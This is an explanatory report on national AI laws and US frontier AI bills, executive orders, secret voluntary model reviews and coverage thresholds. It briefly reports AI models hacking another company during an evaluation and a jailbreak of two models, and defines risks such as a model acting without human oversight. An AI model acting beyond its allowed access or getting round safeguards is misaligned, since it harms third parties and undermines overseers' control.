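# National AI frameworks sent to legislatures: what they contain for frontier AI and how they differ

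## What is a national AI framework, and which ones are before legislatures?

A national AI framework is a single set of rules, enacted or proposed, on how companies may build and use artificial intelligence across a country. Some frameworks cover every kind of AI, from hiring software to companion chatbots for teenagers. The rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, are usually much narrower and cover only a few companies and a few very bad outcomes. The main US bill defines these outcomes as catastrophic risk and sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

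By early December 2026, the European Union, South Korea and Japan had framework laws in force. The US Congress had passed none, though its members had made several detailed proposals on frontier models. Australia's government had announced a plan for a bill, and the United Kingdom had no bill.

The word "framework" causes some confusion because people use it for documents of very different weight. The White House used it for a list of requests to Congress. In US bills, a "frontier AI framework" is a developer's own written rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. "Safety framework" is a clearer name for that company document.

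### Terms that recur

A frontier model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text, code or images. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so frontier bills tend to treat theft of weights as an emergency.

Legislators wanted a test of "most capable" that a company can apply before anyone knows what a model can do. Many chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which a group of US House members introduced in July 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, while 30,000 such chips running continuously would take a little under six weeks.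 The threshold therefore covers companies with very large data centres and excludes nearly everyone else.

The company that trains a model is its developer. A company or public body that uses the model in its own product, service or decisions is a deployer. For example, a bank that builds its customer service on another firm's model is only a deployer. A laboratory that trains a model and also sells a chatbot is both.

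In a federal country, legislators also have to decide how a national law affects local ones. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law, and Congress can choose how far it goes. Congress can set a federal floor, which is a minimum standard that states may exceed, or a federal ceiling, which they may not exceed. The FRONTIER Act has lost support among some safety advocates and some Democrats because of its preemption clause.

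In US bills, Congress often writes a duty in general terms and leaves the detail to an agency, which makes rules with the force of law. In the usual procedure, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and publishes a final rule with its reasons. A court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored serious objections or went beyond the statute.

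The FRONTIER Act would set 180-day deadlines for three such rules. One would specify the minimum contents of a safety framework, another would cover the licensing of the private bodies that judge developers' safeguards, and the third would define when a change to a model or safety framework is large enough to trigger new duties. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could also raise the compute and spending thresholds by rule. Even after enactment, the text of the bill would therefore contain only part of what a company would have to do.

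### Forms and legal force

A framework can reach a legislature in several forms, and only a statute binds a company.

The US president can recommend legislation but cannot introduce a bill, so the White House recommendations of March 2026 had no effect until a member of Congress chose to turn some of them into legal text. An executive order has more force because it directs federal agencies, but it can create new duties for private companies only if a statute already gives the president that power. The next president can also revoke it.

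In September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". The bill text in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes its definition of AI from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Only Congress can amend that statute, so the order cannot change the definition.

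In an outline, lawmakers list what they intend to put in a bill. The outline contains no operative language, so nobody can test it for loopholes until the sponsors write the text.

A discussion draft is the full legal text of a bill before anyone files it. Its purpose is to draw comments from lawmakers and experts before formal introduction (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). The first page of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) is laid out like a bill, including the formula that Mr. Obernolte "introduced the following bill", but the bill number, committee and statement of purpose are blank, and the words "DISCUSSION DRAFT" stand at the top. Press reports sometimes describe such a draft as "introduced", although the sponsors have not yet filed it.

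An introduced bill has a number and a committee, but it binds no one. Before it can become law, the committee must decide whether to hold hearings, amend the text and vote it out; both chambers must pass the same text; and the president must sign it. Most bills stop in committee. The tracking site LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act at "25% progression", but that figure marks only the stage a bill has reached, and every newly introduced bill gets it.

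The US has no close equivalent to a government bill. In a parliamentary system, ministers draft the bill, the cabinet approves it, and the same ministers usually command the majority that will vote on it. Japan's cabinet sent its AI bill to the Diet, the national parliament, in February 2025, and it became law by the end of May. The European Union uses a variant in which only the European Commission may propose a law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments must then agree on it. The EU AI Act took about three years to pass this way.

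A statute's duties bind only from the dates written into it. Those in the EU AI Act start in stages over several years. Delay is also an issue in the newest US proposals. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, for example, would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast the technology moves. After enactment, an agency normally has to write rules and hire people before the duties have much effect.

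### How the US proposals arose

Several states acted before Congress did, and California, New York and Illinois have now all enacted frontier AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, groups these laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The sequence of federal action begins with the prospect of many different state laws.

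On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing two White House advisers, one for AI and cryptocurrency and the other for science and technology, to draft a legislative recommendation together. The recommendation, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, came out on 20 March 2026. The law firm Steptoe counts seven objectives in it, including the preemption of burdensome state AI laws, and notes that the administration wanted existing regulators to oversee AI, without a new federal AI body. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a fellow Republican, had already introduced a much more prescriptive rival bill.

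The first detailed congressional text on frontier models to follow was the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts that Illinois legislators had just passed their frontier bill and the White House had just issued an order on AI security. The draft's first title dealt with frontier models, and the draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the first title opened with definitions and provisions on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models.

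The draft also proposed blocking some state laws for three years, and that clause drew most of the criticism. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption.

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan and four others. The six sponsors are split evenly between the parties. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the bill as drawn from the larger draft and centred on audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. The House referred the bill the same day to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, each for the provisions within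 its jurisdiction. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no later action.

In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills across both chambers by September, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that in the middle of that month no bill, including the FRONTIER Act, had a critical mass of support.

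Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also proposed a bill for a testing programme in the Energy Department, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed one that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models. The Republican leadership showed little interest in any of these ideas. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that companies "can self-regulate", and Trump called the alarm over AI a "hoax".

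The administration meanwhile made its own arrangements. On 29 September it paired the "super intelligence" order with an industry accord, and Vice President JD Vance spoke in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). This approach has become less light-touch in practice than it looks on paper. The Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release.

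On 19 November, after the elections, three House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Beyer called it a "roadmap" and asked experts to comment on the forthcoming bill text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs described the proposal as a floor that states could build on.

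Also on 19 November, Trahan released revised FRONTIER provisions, this time without Obernolte, though Trahan has said the two are still talking. The revision does not by itself change H.R. 9925, because a sponsor cannot replace the text of a bill that is already in committee. The committee would have to adopt the changes as an amendment, or Trahan would have to file a new bill.

The outline did not stay an outline for long. On 2 December its sponsors published the full discussion draft, as Beyer's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, announced. In the same week Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. That left three texts that Hashim and colleagues regard as serious frontier bills. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They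 differ in how hard they press:

- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to standards that the government sets.

None of the three texts would displace stricter state laws. This is a large shift from March, less than nine months earlier, when the White House asked for preemption and no new regulator. But Republican support has fallen over the same period. The July bill had three Republican sponsors, while the SAFE AI Act has one and the other two current texts have none.

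### What changes in January 2027

The current Congress, the 119th, ends at noon on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, along with its number. As of early December, H.R. 9925 has about four weeks left, with no sign of a committee vote. The MONITOR Act, which is only days old, is in the same position. The SAFE AI Act cannot lapse because its sponsors have not filed it.

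A member can file the text of a lapsed bill again on the first day of the new Congress. The bill then receives a new number and a new referral, sponsors have to sign up again, and committee work starts over. One bill that lapsed in the previous Congress, whose text GovInfo preserves, would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models. In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senator Amy Klobuchar were still working on a successor to a different AI bill, which they had got through committee in the previous Congress.

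The larger change is that Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, when they will pick the committee chairs and set the floor schedule. Until now, the leaders with those powers have seen no need to act or no time to do it. By contrast, Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats in the minority, pointed to Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has asked for strong federal standards with independent testing, and opposes preemption if the federal standard is weak. A Democratic Congress therefore seems more likely to start from the December texts than from the White House recommendations.

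It still cannot legislate alone. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so some Republican votes will probably be necessary. The president can also veto whatever passes, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. It is hard to judge how large an obstacle Trump would be. He has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president, which leaves little room for a statute. But if his administration is already asking for outside auditors and clearing models before release, a bill that writes some of this into law might depart less from current practice than his rhetoric suggests.

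### Frameworks in other countries

Outside the US, a few jurisdictions have more settled frameworks, but most have less in place. The table gives the type and status of the main frameworks, including the US texts.

| Jurisdiction | Framework | Type | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | Statute | In force since August 2024; duties start in stages |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Statute | In force since January 2026 |
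| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Statute | Fully in force since September 2025 |
| United States | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced bill | In two House committees since 23 July 2026; lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
| United States | Revised FRONTIER provisions | Sponsor's revised text | Released 19 November 2026 |
| United States | SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Outline 19 November 2026; full text 2 December 2026 |
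| United States | MONITOR Act | Introduced bill | Introduced in the Senate in the week to 4 December 2026; lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
| Australia | Planned AI bill | Government plan | Announced November 2026; not yet before parliament |
| United Kingdom | None | None | No government bill on frontier AI |

In July 2024 the new British government told Parliament that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. Somewhat surprisingly, it has not brought forward such a bill.

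Four other large countries have taken different routes:

- In Canada the government did introduce a bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as part of a larger package. It lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and every unfinished government bill with it.
- Brazil's Senate passed a broad AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house.
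- India's government published guidelines in November 2025 that lean on existing law instead of a new AI statute.
- China has regulated mostly through binding measures from government departments, such as the 2023 rules on generative AI services, and its legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law with effect from January 2026. It has not gathered these into one general AI statute.

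### The parts that most frameworks share

The frameworks differ in form, but their contents overlap a good deal. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares US state bills with the EU AI Act and companies' voluntary frameworks. It finds that the broad outlines are becoming clear, but governments still disagree on definitions and scope. The study warns that such details have obstructed legislation before, and the US record so far is consistent with that warning.

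The FRONTIER Act is a convenient guide to the usual parts of a framework because it is short and puts most of them in separate sections. Its one large omission is rules for deployers, which it leaves mainly to other laws.

- **Coverage.** A definition of the models and companies within reach, by training compute, revenue, spending or some mixture of these.
- **Developers' duties.** Typically a published safety framework, a transparency report with each new model, and reports to the government of critical safety incidents such as stolen weights or loss of control.
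- **Deployers' duties.** Rules for the businesses and public bodies that put models to use. The EU AI Act has them; the FRONTIER Act preserves the states' power to write their own.
- **Outside checks.** An audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and in some texts a judgement by a licensed private body, an independent verification organisation (IVO), or by the government, on whether the safeguards are good enough.
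- **An agency in charge.** An existing regulator or a new one, with powers to make rules, receive reports and license the checkers.
- **Penalties and emergency powers.** Fines for breaches and, in the stronger texts, an order that suspends or restricts a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.
- **Relation to local law.** A clause that settles which state or provincial rules survive.

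## What did the White House ask Congress to enact?

On 20 March 2026 the White House released the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a four-page document addressed to Congress. Each of its seven parts opens with a sentence of principle, followed by a short list of things Congress should do or avoid. The lists contain 27 items in all. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told Fox News that he wanted them in law "this year" (*White House unveils its first federal AI framework*). CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, contrasts the document with the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which dealt mostly with the work of federal agencies. The March document contains no instructions for the executive branch.

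### The seven parts

The table lists the requests in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in the order of the document.

| Part | What Congress should do | What Congress should not do |
|---|---|---|
| I. Children | Give parents control over privacy, screen time and content; set age checks for AI services that minors are likely to use; require features that reduce sexual exploitation and self-harm; confirm that existing child privacy law covers AI | Set ambiguous content standards or open-ended liability; displace states' general child protection laws |
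| II. Communities | Keep the cost of data centres off household electricity bills; speed up permits for data centres and their power supply; step up action against AI scams; give national security agencies the capacity to understand frontier models; help small businesses adopt AI | No limits listed |
| III. Intellectual property | Consider letting rights holders bargain collectively with AI companies; consider a federal law against unauthorised digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness; monitor the court cases | Influence the courts' decision on whether training on copyrighted work is fair use; settle when a licence is necessary |
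| IV. Speech | Stop the federal government from pressing AI companies to change content for partisan or ideological reasons; give citizens a means of redress | No limits listed |
| V. Innovation | Set up regulatory sandboxes; open federal datasets for AI training; rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards | Create a new federal rulemaking body for AI |
| VI. Workforce | Add AI training to existing education and apprenticeship programmes; study how AI changes the tasks within jobs; fund more technical help from land-grant universities | Use regulation to bring the training about |
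| VII. State laws | Preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens | Preempt general laws on fraud, consumers and children, zoning laws, or rules on a state's own use of AI |

The clearest duties on AI companies are in the section on children. The White House asks Congress to require age checks, which a parent's word might satisfy, and safety features on services that minors are likely to use. CSET suggests that this emphasis may reflect support for child safety in both parties, or that putting popular proposals first might make the preemption at the end easier to accept.

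The request on electricity bills builds on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which technology companies promised earlier in March to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their data centres need. Kratsios wanted Congress to write the pledge into law.

The White House mostly wanted Congress to stay out of copyright. The administration believes that training on copyrighted material is legal, but accepts that others disagree and prefers to let the courts decide. *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (Kim and O'Brien, 2026) reports that AI Progress, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, welcomed this language. Judges had largely sided with AI developers up to then, so the industry had good reason to leave the matter with them.

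The part on speech is unusual because the White House asked Congress to restrain the executive branch. CSET suggests that the aim was to stop later administrations from reversing this one's policy on political bias in AI.

A regulatory sandbox, mentioned in the fifth part, lets a company try out a product under relaxed rules. The workforce requests are mild, and CSET expects the study of job tasks could win votes from both parties.

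The last part covers preemption, which CSET regards as the underlying goal of the whole document. States would keep general laws, but the White House said they should not regulate the development of AI, unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, or penalise a developer when someone else breaks the law with its model. These three categories are broad. For example, it is unclear whether the second would protect the use of AI to make decisions about hiring or health care.

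### The one item on frontier models

Only one of the 27 requests mentions frontier models. It is in the part on communities, between an item on scams against the elderly and one on grants for small businesses. The White House asked Congress to ensure that the appropriate national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand what frontier models can do, and that they plan how to address any security concerns, partly by consulting the developers.

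The item is about agencies and mentions developers only as people to consult. It does not define a frontier model, set a compute threshold, name the agencies or suggest a budget. Of the parts that most frameworks share, the White House addressed three. It opposed creating a new agency to take charge, took a position on state law, and made a narrow request about liability. It did not ask for safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, tests or audits.

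Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, agreed that the agencies should make such plans. But according to his office's *Warner Statement on the White House's AI Legislative Framework* (2026), the committee had passed bills requiring them two years in a row, and Trump's allies in Congress blocked the provisions both times.

The omissions matter more because of the White House's other requests. If Congress had enacted the whole list, states could no longer have regulated how companies develop frontier models, and no new federal body would have done so instead. Congress could in theory have filled the gap with a later statute. CSET doubts that the administration wanted this, and infers that it would prefer Congress to bar the states from acting and then pass no rules of its own. General laws on fraud or consumer protection would still have applied, but these mostly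 take effect after harm occurs.

### Reasons, criticisms and replies

The administration mainly argued that AI rules should be uniform nationwide. Kratsios wanted "one national policy", and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that 50 state regimes would stifle innovation and endanger America's lead in the AI race. The White House also argued against state rules on AI development in particular, saying that development is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security.

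In March, fewer states had broad AI laws than this suggests. Kim and O'Brien counted four, Colorado, California, Utah and Texas, with laws that set some rules for AI across the private sector. Even a few conflicting laws can cause real trouble, since a developer would rather not train one model for California and another for Texas. That is a reason to have a single rule, but the rule could be strict or lenient, because a demanding federal safety standard would end the patchwork just as well as a minimal one.

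Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained that the White House document had no strong accountability for AI companies and would leave the industry as "the Wild West". Safety advocates wanted protection against out-of-control AI agents and the widespread replacement of human workers, but the White House had addressed neither. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI dismissed the training proposals as minor.

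The best reply is probably political. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission who now works at the Abundance Institute, saw the document as an attempt "to build a larger tent". He thought it covered the main sticking points that might stop an AI bill, even if nobody got everything they wanted. A defender could add that officials need to understand frontier models before they can write good rules for them, so the government should build technical capacity first. That would justify a delay, but it is less clear why the states should have to stop regulating in the meantime.

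The attempt to build a broader coalition did not get a law passed. House Republican leaders endorsed the document at once. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) reports that on the same day, dozens of House Democrats, including Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, introduced a bill to repeal Trump's December order against state AI laws. Democrats who expected to win Congress in November also had little reason to provide the Senate votes a bill needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Unveils AI Legislative Plan for Skeptical Congress* (2026).

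Republicans also disagreed among themselves about what to enact. Senator Blackburn had released a discussion draft of her rival bill two days before the White House published its list. The bill would give developers a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and would displace state laws only where they conflict with its protections. In a statement to NPR, quoted in *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), Blackburn called the White House document a "roadmap".

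According to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), some Democrats still feared in October that Republicans would force a bill through after the election, before the new Congress sits. Congress had passed no such bill by early December.

### The June order on advanced AI

Meanwhile, the administration moved far from its March position on frontier models without going through Congress. In early May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had wanted rapid innovation without guardrails. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials compared the next step to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves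 new drugs.

The executive order that followed was weaker than an FDA for AI. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) links the delay to reported calls from Sacks, who had left his White House role by then, and other technology leaders. *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes the unsigned draft, which a source sent to Gizmodo. The draft provided for voluntary government access to models up to 90 days before their wider release. The version Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, shortened that period to 30 days.

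Most of the order concerns the defence of government and private computer systems. The section on frontier models, in the text from the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things:

1. **A classified benchmark.** The agencies test models for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".
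2. **A voluntary framework.** A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will have it early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Unlike the compute threshold in the FRONTIER Act, the order's threshold depends on classified tests, so a developer may have to ask the government whether the order covers its model. The tests also measure only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside the order's definition.

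The 30 days are counted back from the model's release to trusted partners, although press reports usually describe them as the 30 days before public release. If partners get a model weeks before everyone else, the government could see it earlier than those reports imply.

Trump also specified that this section does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. Senator Bernie Sanders called it "good news" that Trump had acknowledged the threat from AI, but complained that a voluntary order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Steinhauser made a similar point. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* quotes both.

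Where the administration had a statute to rely on, it could force a company to act. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export control powers to make Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The stated reason was a national security concern, which officials later described as a narrow jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. After private negotiations, the department lifted the controls on 30 June. This account comes from a letter by five Democratic senators, which Senator Gillibrand's office quotes at length in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

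A developer that had watched this happen would probably hesitate to decline a voluntary review. Officials later worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

### The voluntary testing framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework by its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials reviewed the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the administration did not plan to publish the framework.

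What outsiders know of the contents comes mainly from people who had heard about the meetings and spoke to the reporters of Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- A covered model is a closed one, meaning that the developer keeps the weights to itself, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition.
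- Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are outside the framework.
- During the review, models stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees may use them and detailed logs of who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are close to their final form, as opposed to early versions.

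The exclusion of open models is the most debatable of these choices. A developer can fix or withdraw a closed model after release but cannot recall weights people have already downloaded, so a check before release is worth more for an open model. But some of the pressure on US policy comes from Chinese open models, and a voluntary American review would hardly reach their developers and would burden only American ones.

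The list of trusted partners is also missing from these accounts. Nobody outside the process knows who the partners are or whether any foreign government could be one.

### The dispute over secrecy

Trump's order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which many people had expected to read. When asked about this, a White House official said the administration does not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified.

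There is a decent argument for keeping the benchmark secret, since developers could train their models to do well on tests they had seen, and a hostile state could learn which capabilities worry the US most. Much of this reasoning does not apply to the framework, which covers confidentiality, intellectual property, the choice of partners and similar matters. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The secrecy was also poorly timed, because OpenAI had just confirmed that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation.

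On 4 August, the day of the industry meeting, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner sent the Senate AI Model Access Letter about Anthropic's models. They accepted that the June intervention might have addressed a real security concern, but they wanted to know what standards the administration applies and under what legal authority. They also argued that if a "black-box" process can cut off American models without warning, companies and governments may hedge by adopting Chinese ones.

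They called for a law, writing that a proper process for evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework", as quoted by MeriTalk. They asked for a reply within 30 days. Schiff's MONITOR Act is one attempt to write such a law.

In September a coalition that included Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, joined Democrats in demanding publication by signing Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secrecy gives big companies a competitive advantage because only they have read the rules. A smaller laboratory has to guess whether its next model will be covered, while its largest rivals know and can plan their releases accordingly.

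On 6 October, two more Democratic senators asked administration officials about the industry's influence on the still-unreleased framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). They had some grounds for asking, because three of the companies under review had commented on the draft. As of early December, there is no sign that the White House has published the framework.

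The public can also no longer see some of the testing itself. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

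## Which models and companies would be covered?

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most capable AI models need a test to identify them. They can use the computation that went into a model, the size of the company behind it, or what the model can do, usually as judged by officials. The US bills and state laws rely mostly on computation and company size. The EU combines computation with official judgement, and Australia has so far announced only a general phrase.

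| Framework | Training compute | Company size | Capability or designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue and AI spending set two higher tiers | Not used |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Over 10^26 | Annual revenue over $500 million brings stricter rules | Not used |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 creates a presumption | Not used | The European Commission can designate a model |
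| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, set by decree | Not used | Further conditions on technology and risk |
| Australia's plan | No figure announced | No figure announced | "Most technologically advanced models" |
| Trump's June 2026 order (voluntary) | Not used | Not used | Classified tests of cyber capabilities |

Japan's AI Promotion Act has no separate tier for frontier models.

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. No model on the market had passed it at the time, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), and xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. The Center, a technology think tank, sees no strong technical basis for the number, but legislators kept it. New York's first version also had a $100 million floor on computing costs and covered distilled models, which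 are smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones. The state dropped both in March 2026 and adopted California's language.

In the EU, a developer whose model passes 10^25 operations must notify the Commission. The developer can then argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but has the burden of showing it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which adjusts details of a statute without requiring a new one.

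South Korea's legislature left the compute threshold to a government decree, which is easier to change than a statute. The decree sets it at 10^26 operations, but to be covered, a system must also meet conditions on how advanced and how risky it is.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act, in the bill text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one that a developer trained on broad data, designed for general output and made adaptable to many distinct tasks. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer.

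The company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on money:

| Tier | Frontier model | Gross revenue, past 36 months | AI development spending, past 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Yes | Any amount | Any amount |
| Large frontier developer | Yes | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Yes | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

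A company must meet both financial tests to enter a tier. Broadly, every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report safety incidents. Large developers must also have a safety framework and an annual audit, and very large ones must meet all these requirements and submit to outside verification.

The amounts are totals over three years, so the lower spending test averages about $333 million a year. Spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company books it for tax or accounting purposes. The revenue test counts all revenue, even if none of it comes from AI. The calculation is repeated on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company could move up a tier in the middle of a financial year.

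The revenue and spending of affiliates also count, so a company cannot escape a tier by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But the definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read strictly, it would exclude a parent that owns the laboratory directly, which is probably not what the sponsors meant. The text has other slips. The version on Rep. Lori Trahan's website prints the compute threshold as "10✖26", which is literally 260 operations. Her office's summary gives 10^26, so the error is unlikely to mislead anyone, but a committee would have to correct the text.

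The FRONTIER Act is less clear about when coverage begins. It includes companies that have "initiated" the training of a frontier model, but defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer halfway through a very large training run could argue that it does not have a frontier model yet. A court might well reject that argument, because it would leave the reference to initiating training with very little effect. California's law avoids the problem. It extends to a developer that "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

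### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Whether the bill covers a model depends on compute. Its developer must then look for the dangers that fit the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which is narrower than it appears from the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion.

The risk must be "foreseeable and material", which excludes freak accidents and remote possibilities. It can arise from developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, so even a model that never leaves the company can pose a catastrophic risk under the legal definition. The model must also contribute materially to harm above the 50-casualty or $1 billion threshold.

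The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

1. **It helps with a weapon.** The model gives assistance that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. Supplying a missing step in the production of a pathogen would qualify.
2. **It acts without meaningful human oversight.** The conduct must be a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Theft by deception is included.
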